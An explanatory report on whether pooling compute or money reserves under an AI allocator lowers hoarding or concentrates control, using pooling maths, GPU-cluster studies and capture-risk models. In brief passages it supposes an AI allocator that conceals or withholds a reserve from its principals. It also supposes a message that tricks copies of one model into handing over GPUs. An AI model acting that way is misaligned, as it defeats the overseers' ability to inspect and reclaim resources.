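# Central reserves controlled by AI: whether they reduce the risk of hoarding or concentrate it

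## What a central reserve is and what counts as hoarding

A central reserve is a single stock of compute or money that many teams draw on when they need more than they planned for. The alternative is for each team to keep its own stock. Organizations have long faced this choice with warehouses and budgets. Those that run many AI agents now face it with compute too, and they have the new option of letting an AI system decide who gets to draw on the reserve.

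Suppose an organization has sixteen teams of AI agents that write software, run experiments, or answer customers. All of them run on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). No team can say exactly how many GPUs it will need next week, because an experiment may fail and have to run again, or a product may draw twice the expected traffic. So each team keeps some GPUs free. The organization could instead pool the spare GPUs and have an AI system hand them out. It would then usually need fewer spare GPUs in total, but the AI system would control far more of them than any team did.

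A reserve here is compute or money that someone keeps unspent for needs that nobody can predict. GPUs waiting for a training run scheduled for next week don't count, because that need is known. A local reserve is one that a single team or agent keeps for itself, and a central reserve is one that many share. The allocator is the person, program or AI system that decides who receives resources from a reserve. The difference between compute and money matters for hoarding because unspent money can be used later, while idle GPU time is lost.

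Real arrangements often combine local and central reserves. Salesforce, the business-software company, gives its staff monthly AI budgets of $100 to $1,000 depending on their role and asks for a business case when someone wants more, according to *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart have also capped staff use of AI. Any money an employee saves for a busy week works as a small local reserve, and the money that pays for exceptions works as a central one, even if nobody at the company would call it a reserve.

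### The running example

The numbers for the sixteen teams are made up for illustration. Each team has enough GPUs for its average week, plus a reserve. Its need varies from week to week with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15 GPUs. If that need follows a bell curve, it falls within 15 GPUs of the average in about 68% of weeks and within 30 in about 95%.

Each team keeps 30 spare GPUs, which is two standard deviations of its weekly demand. A team runs short only when its demand exceeds the average by more than that, which happens in about 2.3% of weeks. The sixteen teams together hold 16 × 30 = 480 spare GPUs.

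The bell curve is a simplification, and it probably understates the risk of a shortfall. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on scheduling for shared GPU clusters, describes how demand for computing tends to come in bursts over hours or minutes. With bursts like that, the chance that demand exceeds a reserve of two standard deviations could be higher than 2.3%.

### Why a hoard is hard to recognize

Hoarding means holding more than foreseeable need justifies, or refusing to release a reserve when it is needed. Congress set a similar limit on size in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act's section on hoarding, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, banned accumulating scarce materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption". A year later Congress let the President make exceptions for businesses with good reason to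 keep large inventories, so a large stock did not automatically count as a hoard.

By this test, a team with 30 spare GPUs is not hoarding, but it can easily look as if it is, because all 30 sit idle in the half of all weeks when the team needs no more than its average. Another team might also keep 30 spare GPUs, although its need varies with a standard deviation of only 5. It would use the last 15 of those spares in about one week in 740, so they are hard to justify. In an ordinary week, a manager would see 30 idle GPUs on both teams.

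Fear of shortage makes it even harder to say what counts as hoarding. Some researchers take more GPUs than they need early in the day to make sure they have them later, Nvidia told the trade publication Computer Weekly. Others have used empty jobs to hold GPUs because they could not get them quickly enough when a problem came up, according to *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an account by the non-profit AI institute Ai2 of its own machines. The people who do this see it as a precaution, but colleagues waiting in the queue see it as hoarding and have a reason to do the same.

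GPUs can also sit idle when nobody is withholding them. *DeepShare* followed a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. The university had split the cluster into twelve parts with fixed monthly quotas, and jobs queued at the quota limits while average use of the GPUs' computing power was 19.8%. Some of the idleness occurred at night, when few people submit jobs, so the quotas don't explain all of it. But because the quotas were monthly and demand rose and fell by the hour, jobs waited while GPUs were unused.

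Poor coordination among AI agents can leave capacity unused, just as hoarding can. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes simulations in which groups of sixteen agents had one job each and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine agents still had a job to submit, and there was room for six jobs on one server and two on the other. After seeing a record that the larger server was working, all nine chose it in all 24 trials with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Six jobs were completed, and the smaller server went unused. Each agent had instructions only to finish its own job, so the unused capacity came from nine agents making the same sensible choice at once.

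The opposite mistake is to assume that a busy GPU is doing useful work. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research questions and a few simulated GPUs, and measured how much of the GPU time was needed to reach the answer. Across eight models, the agents used 52% of the time for needed work and 22% for unneeded work, and left 26% idle. A monitor that records only whether a GPU is busy would have shown 74% utilization. These percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of AI research, because the researchers kept the tasks on which waste persisted. But they show how a team could hold GPUs it has no use for and still report high utilization.

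It is just as hard to tell from outside whether money is being hoarded. The Los Angeles Times' *Parks agency had money problems years before scandal, audit finds* (2013) recounts that a $54 million surplus was discovered at California's parks department in 2012, while the state was threatening to close dozens of parks, and that the director had to resign. The public took the whole sum for hidden money, but only $20.4 million fit that description. The California State Auditor's *Department of Parks and Recreation* (2013) traced the other $33.5 million largely to an adjustment by the state's Department of Finance, which had changed a figure to reflect a law that had not yet passed.

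To tell a prudent reserve from a hoard, one therefore needs to know how much the holder's needs have varied and what happened when somebody else asked for the stock. A count of idle chips or unspent dollars does not show either.

### Three quantities behind the question

Whether a central reserve under AI control makes hoarding less of a danger depends on three quantities that are easy to run together:

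1. The total held in reserve, across all holders. For the sixteen teams this is 480 GPUs.

2. The largest stock under one controller, meaning the most that a single person, program or AI system can move without anyone else's help. For the sixteen teams this is 30 GPUs.

3. How easily people can take the stock back, which covers both how long it takes and how far it depends on the allocator's cooperation.

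The largest stock under one controller can be bigger than the records show. If the sixteen teams keep their separate reserves of 30 but one AI system manages them all through a single administrator account, that system can move 480, even though the records still list sixteen separate stocks.

A change can improve one of these quantities and worsen another. Pooling usually lowers the total and raises the largest stock under one controller. Keeping the reserves local holds each stock down, but an executive who needs the spare GPUs back in an emergency then has to get them from sixteen teams, where a central reserve might take a single order. (That advantage disappears if the central allocator is able to ignore or delay the order.)

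Lending out idle GPUs puts more of them to use, but a team may have to wait to get its own back. At Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, teams have guaranteed shares of the GPUs, and jobs from a shared queue run on whatever the teams aren't using. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) gives an example with three teams: one uses 64 of its 80 GPUs, another uses 24 of its 40, and the third uses none of its 32, which leaves 64 for the queue. A team that wants its GPUs back can wait 20 to 30 minutes while the jobs borrowing them shut down. Cutting a team's quota also doesn't stop the jobs already running under it.

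Such comparisons are fair only at the same level of protection against shortages. If each of the sixteen teams cut its reserve from 30 GPUs to 20, the total and the largest single stock would both fall by a third, but each team would run short in about 9% of weeks, up from 2.3%.

### Capture, misdirection and defence of the reserve

Even a reserve of a sensible size can fail the people it is for if it is captured, meaning that control of it passes to a person or system not entitled to it. For example, an intruder who steals the password of one team's allocator and runs private jobs on the team's 30 spare GPUs has captured a local reserve.

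With misdirection, the rightful allocator is still in charge but the resources go to the wrong use. Pakhomov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model during training) a team should adopt. Within half an hour, the results showed that eight of them could not pass the stated test, but Claude trained all nine to the end. It reached the right answer after 19 hours, when a careful schedule would have taken 4, and held about $520 worth of GPU time. Claude was entitled to use those GPUs and kept them busy 93% of the time.

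Defence of the reserve means an allocator acting to stop its principals, the people on whose behalf it holds the stock, from reducing, inspecting or taking it back. The $20.4 million in California is a human example. The department's budget officer told the California State Auditor about noticing in 2011 that the balance reported for the governor's budget was lower than the one in the state controller's records. Two senior managers told the officer to change nothing, because accurate figures might cost the department part of its state funding. By one manager's account, the gap had begun years earlier as a simple error, so the managers could defend the hidden money just by leaving the wrong number in place.

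None of the three requires hoarding. An intruder may spend a captured reserve within an hour, and an allocator may defend a stock that is not too large.

### How much the AI controls

"Controlled by AI" can describe arrangements with very different risks. It helps to ask who holds the credentials that actually move GPUs or money.

At the low end, software applies a fixed rule. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes a controller that shifts GPUs from serving customers to research overnight and returns them before the morning peak, using queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) to decide how many. An AI may write such a rule. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an AI coding agent of that name found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported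 that algorithms the agent had optimized were in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The scheduling rule was ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, so people could examine it before deploying it.

A further step is for an AI to recommend releases from the reserve, which a person must approve. The AI might forecast each team's needs and rank the requests. The protection this gives depends on whether the person has enough time and information to refuse.

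At the high end, the AI holds the credentials and can move resources without anyone's approval. The agents in *ComputeWise* had this kind of power, but only over what ran on four simulated GPUs, or eight in one task, far less than a whole organization's reserve. Evidence on AI-run reserves at an organization's scale is scarce, so this report has to use evidence from inventories, public budgets and finance instead. The match is imperfect because people or simple formulas allocate the resources in those cases.

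The arguments about capture, misdirection and defence apply most strongly where the AI holds the credentials to move the resources itself. People may then learn of a bad decision only after it has taken effect, and they may need the same AI to get the stock back. The arguments still apply where a fixed rule or a person controls releases, because an intruder can alter the rule and a bad forecast can mislead the person. But a fixed rule will not start concealing the stock in response to a planned cut, and a person who must approve each release has a chance to catch a mistake before the GPUs move.

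Three arrangements are meant to limit these dangers while preserving the savings that come from pooling. In the simplest, people hold the reserve, and AI agents can request resources but cannot release them. Under layered approval, several reviewers must approve each release in turn. Split custody divides the stock, or the authority over it, so that no single holder can move the whole reserve.

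## Whether pooling shrinks the total reserve

The sixteen teams keep 480 spare GPUs between them because each prepares for its own worst weeks. Those weeks rarely come to all sixteen at once. When one team needs 25 GPUs more than its average, another may need 20 fewer, and a pool can give those 20 to the first team. Pooling saves GPUs to the extent that the rises and falls in the teams' demand cancel out.

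### The square-root saving

Suppose each team's weekly need has a standard deviation of σ and each reserve covers z standard deviations. One team then holds zσ, and n teams with separate reserves hold nzσ in total. When the needs are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the combined need has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of √n·σ. A pool that covers z of those standard deviations holds √n·zσ.

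For the sixteen teams, σ is 15, z is 2 and √n is 4. The pool therefore needs 4 × 30 = 120 GPUs instead of 480. In *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, Bimpikis and Markakis credit this rule to a 1979 paper by Eppen on stocks of goods. Eppen found that pooling also divides the expected cost of idle stock and shortages by √n.

The pool of 120 GPUs runs short in 2.3% of weeks, as often as a single team with 30 of its own. But with separate reserves, at least one of the sixteen teams runs short in about 31% of weeks, usually while others have GPUs to spare. The pool prevents most of those shortages. The remaining shortages are larger, averaging about 22 GPUs compared with 5 or 6 for a single team, and somebody has to decide which teams go without. Pooling also increases the largest stock under one controller from 30 GPUs to 120.

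### When needs rise together

The teams' needs may not be independent, since a product launch or a conference deadline can raise many of them in the same week. AI agents built on the same model may add to this because they can all respond to a situation in the same way. In the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues, for example, nine agents crowded onto one server.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two needs move together: it is 0 for independent needs and 1 for needs that rise and fall in lockstep. If every pair of teams has the same correlation, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the combined need. The pool then has to hold zσ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). For the sixteen teams this gives:

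| Correlation between teams | GPUs in the pool | Saving against 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 190 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 281 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 379 | 21% |
| 1 | 480 | none |

However many teams join, pooling can't shrink the total reserve by more than 1 − √ρ. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, that limit is 45%, and sixteen teams already get most of it.

If a planner assumes that the teams' demands are independent and builds a pool of 120 GPUs, but the correlation is actually 0.3, the pool runs short in about one week in five. The teams would have been safer with separate reserves of 30 GPUs each.

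Pooling also saves less when needs are occasionally extreme. Bimpikis and Markakis study needs with heavy tails, where very large values are much more common than a bell curve allows. The chance that need exceeds a large amount x falls roughly as 1/x^α, so a smaller α means more frequent extremes. For the family of distributions they analyze, with α above 1 and up to 2, pooling across n teams divides the total reserve by n^((α−1)/α). At α = 2 the distribution is the bell curve and the divisor is √n. At α = 1.5 the divisor for the sixteen teams would be about 2.5, which would reduce their 480 GPUs to about 190. At α = 1.2 they would still need about 302. The saving shrinks because one team's extreme week dominates the total, and quiet weeks at the other fifteen are too small to offset it.

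The formula may even overstate the savings from pooling. Bimpikis and Markakis simulated 50 locations and found that pooling cut costs by a factor of 7.07 when demand followed a bell curve. With a slightly different kind of heavy-tailed distribution and α = 1.5, costs fell by a factor of 2.51, where the formula predicts 3.68. As evidence that such tails exist, they cite an estimated α of 1.2 for book sales at Amazon and add their own estimate of about 1.4 for sneakers at a North American retailer. Those estimates describe how sales differ from product to product, so they are only a loose guide to how one team's GPU needs vary from week to week.

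### When the best pool is larger than what it replaces

So far the level of protection has been fixed, and only the number of GPUs needed to provide it has varied. An organization may instead set its reserve by weighing the cost of an idle GPU against the cost of a missing one. Pooling can then raise the amount it ought to hold.

Suppose there are two units, again with made-up numbers. In any week, each unit independently has a 75% chance of needing no GPUs and a 25% chance of needing 100. Keeping a GPU for the week costs $30 whether or not anyone uses it, and lacking one that somebody needs costs $100. A GPU is therefore worth keeping if the chance that somebody will need it is above 30%, which means the reserve should be large enough to cover all need in at least 70% of weeks.

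On its own, a unit would use 100 GPUs in only 25% of weeks, so it should hold none. In a pool of two units, at least one needs GPUs in 1 − 0.75² = 44% of weeks, so the first 100 are worth keeping. Both need them in only about 6% of weeks, so a second 100 are not worth keeping. Pooling therefore raises the best total stock from 0 to 100 GPUs.

The larger stock saves money. Without GPUs, the two units lose an average of $5,000 a week to shortages. The pool pays $3,000 for its GPUs and loses $625 to the shortages that remain.

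Gerchak and He (2001), in *On the Relation Between the Benefits of Risk Pooling and the Variability of Demand*, explain that pooling can't raise the cost, because a pool could always hold the sum of the separate stocks and do at least as well as before. This holds for any pattern of needs, independent or not. The argument doesn't guarantee that the total stock won't grow, and Gerchak and He give an example in which two holders keep nothing separately but one unit together. Gerchak and Mossman (1992) give an earlier example in *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs*.

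Gerchak and He also asked what happens when needs vary more widely around the same average. If every deviation from the average grows in the same proportion, pooling saves more money, but the best stock may rise or fall. It rises if it was already above the average need and falls if it was below.

Pooling can raise the stock with any right-skewed demand, meaning demand that is usually modest and occasionally very large. Yang and Schrage (2009) proved this in *Conditions that cause risk pooling to increase inventory*. Aydın, Guler and Kayış (2012), in *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products*, spell out the result for two independent demands with the same distribution. If that distribution is right-skewed, there is always some range of costs in which the pool should hold more than the two holders did separately. And for any target of 50% or more, there is some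 right-skewed distribution for which pooling raises the stock.

Aydın and colleagues show that if needs follow bell curves, pooling lowers the best stock exactly when the target is above 50%. The dividing line is higher for skewed needs. If two teams' needs follow an exponential distribution, a standard skewed curve, pooling raises the best stock whenever the target is below about 72%. Yang and Schrage found that pooling can also raise the best stock with bell curves and other common distributions when only some customers will accept a substitute. Something similar could happen if some jobs run only on a particular type of GPU.

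The running example aims to cover need in 97.7% of weeks, far above both lines. Even that target isn't always high enough for pooling to shrink the total reserve. Suppose each of the sixteen teams independently needs 100 extra GPUs in one week out of fifty, perhaps to repeat a large training run that failed, and otherwise needs none. A team with no reserve is covered in 98% of weeks, which meets the target. A pool with no reserve covers every team in only 72% of weeks, and it has to hold 200 GPUs to meet the same target.

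This is an exception to Gerchak and He's remark, in a footnote, that pooling always reduces a stock sized by its service level (the required chance of meeting demand). The remark is right when planners translate the service level into a fixed number of standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. If planners use the actual chance of a shortage instead, the remark can be wrong.

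A pool larger than the reserves it replaced is not necessarily a sign of hoarding, since it may cover emergencies that nobody covered before. But a controller that just wanted more could make the same argument. To check it, people need the teams' record of past needs and need to know how much weight the controller gives to avoiding a shortage. For an AI allocator, that weight depends on how heavily its training or instructions penalize running short.

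### Local reserves that survive pooling

All these savings assume that the teams give up their own reserves when the pool opens. A team that doubts the pool will help in time has good reason to keep some of its reserve, and it doesn't need permission to do so. Researchers at Ai2, for example, occupied GPUs with empty jobs.

Suppose each team keeps a fraction k of its old reserve, and the organization sizes the pool as if the teams had kept nothing. The total is then k·nzσ + √n·zσ, which is less than the original nzσ only if k is below 1 − 1/√n, or 75% for sixteen teams. If every team keeps half, the local reserves come to 240 GPUs and the total to 360. If they keep 75%, the total is the original 480, and if they keep everything, it is 600. With a correlation of 0.3, the pool has to hold 281 GPUs, so the total falls only if the teams keep less than about 41%, instead of 75%.

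Planners can make the pool smaller if they know what the teams have kept. If each team openly keeps 15 GPUs, the pool has to cover only the part of each team's need that exceeds 15. If the teams' needs are independent, a pool of roughly 60 GPUs would be enough, for a total reserve of about 300 instead of 360. But a team has a reason not to disclose a private reserve if it expects to get a smaller share of the pool as a result.

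Public budgets provide some evidence, by analogy, on whether a formal reserve replaces savings held elsewhere. American states have long carried surpluses in their general fund, the main account for ordinary spending. In the second half of the twentieth century, most also set up a budget stabilization fund, a separate account for bad years. In *Essays on the Political Economy of State Government Saving*, a West Virginia University doctoral dissertation, Wagner (1999) asked whether the 44 states with such funds ended up saving more.

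Wagner compared each state with its own past, using records from 1945 to 1996. The statistical model of a state's savings included one term for the year the state adopted the fund and another for the year it first paid money in. These could be years apart. Ohio, for example, adopted its fund in 1981 but had nothing in it until 1985. Wagner measured savings both by how much the state added each year, as a share of revenue, and by its total balance across both accounts.

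In 28 of the 44 states, the total balance showed no statistically significant increase, and in two of these, Louisiana and Texas, it fell significantly. In the other 16 states it rose, by an average of nearly 6% of their 1996 budgets. Of these, only Kentucky also began setting aside a significantly larger share of its revenue each year, so the other 15 must have built up their balances mainly by holding money longer. Wagner concluded that in most states the new fund had only replaced savings in the general fund.

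That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The estimated gain for California was about $1.2 billion, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of about $1.5 billion, so the estimate is compatible with either no gain or a large one. Wagner also cites a study by Knight and Levinson that used data from 1984 to 1997 and found nearly the opposite. In their data, each extra dollar in a stabilization fund went with an extra dollar in the state's total balance, as if the funds had not replaced any other savings.

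Replacement disappointed the states, which had created the funds to save more, but an organization pools its GPUs so that the central reserve will replace local ones. If teams behaved as Wagner thought most states did, they would run down their local reserves as the central one grew, and the total would fall toward 120. If they behaved as in Knight and Levinson's data, they would keep their local reserves, and the total would approach 600. The comparison with states probably makes pooling look more effective than it would be, because a state legislature controls both of its accounts and loses little by treating them as one, while a team that gives up its spare GPUs has to rely on somebody else to return them.

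Withdrawal rules seem to have affected how much states saved. Four states, Arizona, Indiana, Michigan and Virginia, allowed withdrawals only under a formula. In Arizona, personal income had to be growing by less than 2% a year and more slowly than its average over the previous seven years. Wagner estimated that withdrawal formulas were associated with gains in total balances about $320 million larger than where the legislature could withdraw money freely. The estimate rests on four states and is only weakly significant, and legislatures that adopted a formula may already have been more careful with money. If the effect is real, a strict rule would protect a pool from casual use, but teams that find it hard to draw on the pool would have more reason to keep their own reserves.

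### Savings measured on GPU clusters

Some companies have measured very large savings from sharing GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU-sharing system at Alibaba Cloud, which rents out access to many AI models. The system cut the number of GPUs Alibaba used to serve 47 language models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%.

The saving was possible because demand was uneven. Across a larger group of 779 models, the least popular 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Each of those GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second on average, although a busy one can handle several. Requests for the popular models came in bursts, so those models needed extra GPUs that were idle between bursts.

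A GPU's memory usually has room for only two or three models, so sharing it among more means loading and unloading models as requests arrive. Earlier systems switched models only after an answer was finished, and an answer took about 17 seconds on average in one of Alibaba's workloads. If each of 100 models gets a request about every 27 seconds, nearly half of them are in the middle of an answer at any moment, so the 100 models still need almost 50 GPUs.

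Aegaeon can switch models in the middle of an answer. A language model produces its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Aegaeon can stop it between two tokens, copy its working data to the computer's main memory, and load another model. The user waiting for the first answer may not notice, because the service can show text that the model produced before the pause. Xiang and colleagues cut switching time by up to 97%, to under a second, and in their tests up to seven models shared a GPU.

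The method depends on some tolerance for delay. When Xiang and colleagues required responses five times as fast as normal, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that keeps two models loaded on each GPU. A pool of GPUs for urgent work would probably save less than Alibaba's did.

The square-root rule gives an 85% reduction for 47 independent reserves, but Alibaba's 82% doesn't confirm it, because the rule applies only to spare capacity and the 82% covers all the GPUs that served the models. One copy of each model would have needed only 104 GPUs, because the 28 smaller models ran on one each and the 19 larger ones on four each. Most of the original 1,192 must therefore have been reserves for bursts and breakdowns, or excess. The 82% probably reflects both the benefit of sharing and the removal of excess. Before the change, the GPUs were busy between 13.3% of the time on the least busy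 installation and 33.9% on the busiest. Afterwards they were still busy only 48.1% of the time, partly because Alibaba keeps spare ones for peaks and faults.

Kafonek and Dorsey report that Runway raised utilization by more than 20 percentage points by lending idle GPUs to the shared queue, while its teams kept their guaranteed quotas. When a team wants its GPUs back, the software stops the borrowing jobs with the lowest priority first and, among jobs of equal priority, the ones that have run for the shortest time. Researchers who use the shared queue have to save their work often, because the software can stop their jobs at any point.

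This gets around the problem of teams keeping local reserves after pooling. In the running example, the sixteen teams would use about 94 of their 480 spare GPUs in an average week, so they could lend out about 386 and still have a claim on all 480. The total reserve would stay the same, but much less of it would sit idle. The drawback is that a team has to wait when it calls its GPUs back. The promise also holds only if there are enough GPUs to meet every claim. Runway's software counts quotas, not machines, so the company blocks any change that would promise the teams more GPUs than it has.

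Both companies measured idle capacity, which can fall without any change in hoarding. A Runway team with twice the quota it needs still has that quota, although the excess does less harm now that others can use it. These results also don't show how well an AI allocator would do, because neither system gave an AI model any discretion. Aegaeon shares out GPU time by fixed scheduling rules, and Runway's software follows the quotas and priorities that people set.

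### How AI agents use what they hold

The size of a reserve depends on how much the teams seem to need, and agents that waste GPUs seem to need more than they do. In the tests by Pakhomov and colleagues, nearly half of the GPU time that agents held was idle or went to unneeded work. GPUs often sat idle because the agent had started a very long job late and had nothing left to run on the others while it finished. Idle time with a job ready to run accounted for only 5% of GPU time.

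The same agent could also differ a great deal from one attempt to the next. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same sixteen training jobs three times and got the right answer each time. The quickest attempt held 6.9 GPU-hours of capacity and the slowest 14.7. An organization that sized its reserve from such records would be preparing for the agent's erratic scheduling as well as for the uncertainty of the research. (Ordinary work may vary less than these selected tasks.)

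When Pakhomov and colleagues told two Claude models to keep their GPUs busy, the share of GPU time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%. It worked better to have the agent first write a plan saying which jobs the answer needed and which early results would make other jobs pointless. An ordinary program then started and stopped the jobs. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time the agents had taken, and with most of them it freed up to 57 GPU-hours in a single run. For some organizations, this may be a cheaper way to reduce the reserve than pooling, and it doesn't put a larger stock under anyone's control.

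The agents in that study had GPUs to themselves, whereas *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents use a shared reserve. In the simulation, four copies of one AI model each manage a small producer's electricity supply. Each producer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) left over by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Its agent can store the surplus in a private battery or contribute it to the shared reserve, and at night it can cut some of the producer's use or draw on the reserve. Each agent has instructions to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The instructions include a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what it provides later, but no request to protect it. The agents can't communicate.

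The shared reserve refills itself a little each day, fastest when it is half full. If it runs empty, it recovers only through contributions. The four agents together need 11 kWh a night from it after using their own surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept that need constant and varied how fast the reserve could refill. They did ten runs of 24 rounds at each setting with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

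All three models kept the reserve at or very close to a healthy level when it could replace 11 kWh a day or more, but overdrew it when it could replace at most 10. At 9.17, the lowest setting, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run, so the agents had met their early needs at the expense of their own later ones.

The agents could have kept the reserve going. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner would do with the same reserve and the same possible actions, and the planner sustained it at every setting. The reserve also lasted in a calculation where each agent looked after only itself but gave enough weight to later rounds, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate, but the experiment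 doesn't show which. More reasoning helped Gemini a good deal but didn't help the other two models.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to GPUs. Two of the three models were small and cheap, and the agents worked under a single set of instructions. The bigger difference is that GPU time comes back every morning however heavily agents used it the day before, so they can't ruin next week's supply by overusing today's. A pool of money is closer to the simulation because what agents spend is gone until somebody replaces it, although money, unlike the simulated resource, doesn't refill fastest when the reserve is half full.

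The simulated reserve also had no allocator. It met every request in full until it ran low, then cut all requests by the same proportion. An allocator that limited withdrawals from the first rounds could probably have kept the reserve going, but only if it had the power to refuse agents energy the reserve still had.

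## How one large stock changes the risk of capture

A pool of 120 GPUs gives an intruder less to take than sixteen reserves of 30 each, but an intruder who gets into the pool can take all of it at once. Pooling therefore tends to lower the average loss and raise the chance of a large one.

### Expected loss and large losses

Suppose, for illustration, that each team's reserve has a 2% chance of capture each year. The sixteen teams, with 30 GPUs each, then lose an average of 16 × 2% × 30 = 9.6 GPUs a year. If the pool of 120 GPUs also has a 2% chance of capture, it loses an average of 2% × 120 = 2.4 GPUs a year. The average loss is lower only because the pool holds fewer GPUs in total, since both arrangements lose an average of 2% of what they hold.

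The local reserves lose 120 GPUs or more only if intruders capture at least four of them in the same year. If the captures are independent, the chance of exactly k of them is C(16, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(16−k), where C(16, k) is the number of ways to pick k teams out of sixteen. Summing this for k = 4 to 16 gives about 0.024%, or one year in roughly 4,200. The pool loses its 120 GPUs in one year out of 50, about 83 times as often. Small losses are more common with local reserves, where at least one team loses its 30 GPUs in about 28% of years.

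Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse a large loss is than a small one. If losing 120 GPUs is four times as bad as losing 30, only the average loss matters and the pool is clearly better. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, losing 120 is sixteen times as bad, and the pool is still slightly better, with about three-quarters of the expected harm of the local reserves. If the harm grows with the cube, losing 120 is 64 times as bad, and the pool's expected harm is about twice that of the local reserves. An organization that could rent 120 GPUs the next morning is probably near the first case, while one that would miss a deadline it can't move may be closer to the last.

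A count of lost GPUs also doesn't show how short the teams run afterwards. A team without a reserve is short by an average of about 6 GPUs a week, including weeks when it has enough. If the pool's 120 GPUs are gone but the teams can still share what they have, their total shortage is about 24. But an intruder who controls the allocator may also stop the sharing, which raises the total to about 96. With a 2% chance of capture, the expected shortage is then 1.9 GPUs a week, the same as for sixteen local reserves. So the pool's advantage in expected harm depends on the teams being able to share without the allocator.

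The two arrangements need not have the same chance of capture. Let p be the yearly chance for a local reserve and q the chance for the pool. Using the sizes from the square-root rule, the local reserves lose n·p·zσ on average and the pool loses q·√n·zσ. The pool loses less when

q < √n·p.

For sixteen teams, √n is 4, so the pool has the lower expected loss if its chance of capture is below 8%. That limit is generous, but it falls when pooling saves less. If the teams' needs have a correlation of 0.3, the pool has to hold 281 GPUs and the limit is 3.4%. If needs are independent but every team quietly keeps half its old reserve, the limit is 4%, because the 240 GPUs left with the teams are still exposed.

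### When local reserves fall together

The figure of 0.024% assumes that one capture doesn't make another more likely. That might be reasonable if sixteen teams with different staff, passwords and software run the reserves, but it is much less so if copies of one AI model run them all. A message that tricks one copy into handing over its GPUs will probably trick the others. A tampered software update or a stolen administrator password could have the same effect. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

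Suppose a tenth of each local reserve's 2% annual chance of capture comes from faults that all the copies share. Each reserve's chance of capture and the average loss of 9.6 GPUs a year stay the same, but in 0.2% of years all sixteen reserves are captured together. The chance of losing 120 GPUs or more rises from 0.024% to about 0.22%, roughly nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared faults. The pool's 2% chance of such a loss is now about nine times that of the local reserves, instead of 83 times.

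The worst possible loss is also larger with local reserves. A shared fault takes all 480 of their GPUs, whereas the pool can never lose more than 120. If the whole 2% came from shared faults, the local reserves would be captured as often as the pool and lose four times as much.

It is hard to say how large the shared part is for copies of a language model. The nine agents that crowded onto one server in the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues show how similarly copies can behave when they see the same evidence. But nobody was attacking those agents, so the simulations don't provide an estimate of how often copies would fall to the same attack. A tenth may well be too low for copies with the same instructions and surrounding software. Using different models for different teams would help against a trick that works on only one model, but not against a stolen password for the cloud account they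 all run on.

### Whether a larger prize draws more attacks

So far we have assumed that the pool has the same 2% chance of capture as a single team's reserve. The pool's chance may be higher, since thieves have more reason to go after 120 GPUs than 30.

Economists often model this kind of rivalry with a contest named after Gordon Tullock. N equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning is its share of everything the rivals spend. If the rivals spend T in total, one that spends x makes an average profit of V·x/T − x. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (T − x)/T², so it keeps spending until V(T − x)/T² falls to 1. Equal rivals each spend T/N, so T = V(N − 1)/N. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

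Total spending is proportional to V, so a prize four times as large draws four times the spending. Across the whole organization, attackers would spend less after pooling, because there are 120 GPUs to win instead of 480, but they would direct all of that spending at one target.

Tullock's contest has no guards, and somebody always wins the prize. A simple way to add guards is to let the chance of capture be a/(a + d), where a is the attackers' effort and d is the guards' effort. An attack effort of 1 against a guard effort of 49 gives the 2% chance for a local reserve. If the pool draws four times the attack but is guarded no better than one team's reserve, its chance of capture is 4/53, or about 7.5%. The average loss is then 9.1 GPUs, close to the 9.6 for local reserves. This roughly matches the condition q < √n·p. The prize grows by a factor of √n, so the attacks do too, and they cancel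 nearly all of the reduction in average loss that pooling would otherwise bring.

A single pool can be guarded better than sixteen separate stocks. Together, the sixteen teams were putting 16 × 49 = 784 units of effort into guarding. If the organization puts all of that effort into guarding the pool, the chance of capture is 4/788, or about 0.5%, and the average loss falls to 0.6 GPUs.

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing 120 GPUs or more |
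|---|---|---|
| Sixteen local reserves, independent | 9.6 | 0.024% |
| Sixteen local reserves, a tenth of captures shared | 9.6 | 0.22% |
| Pool, same chance of capture as one team | 2.4 | 2% |
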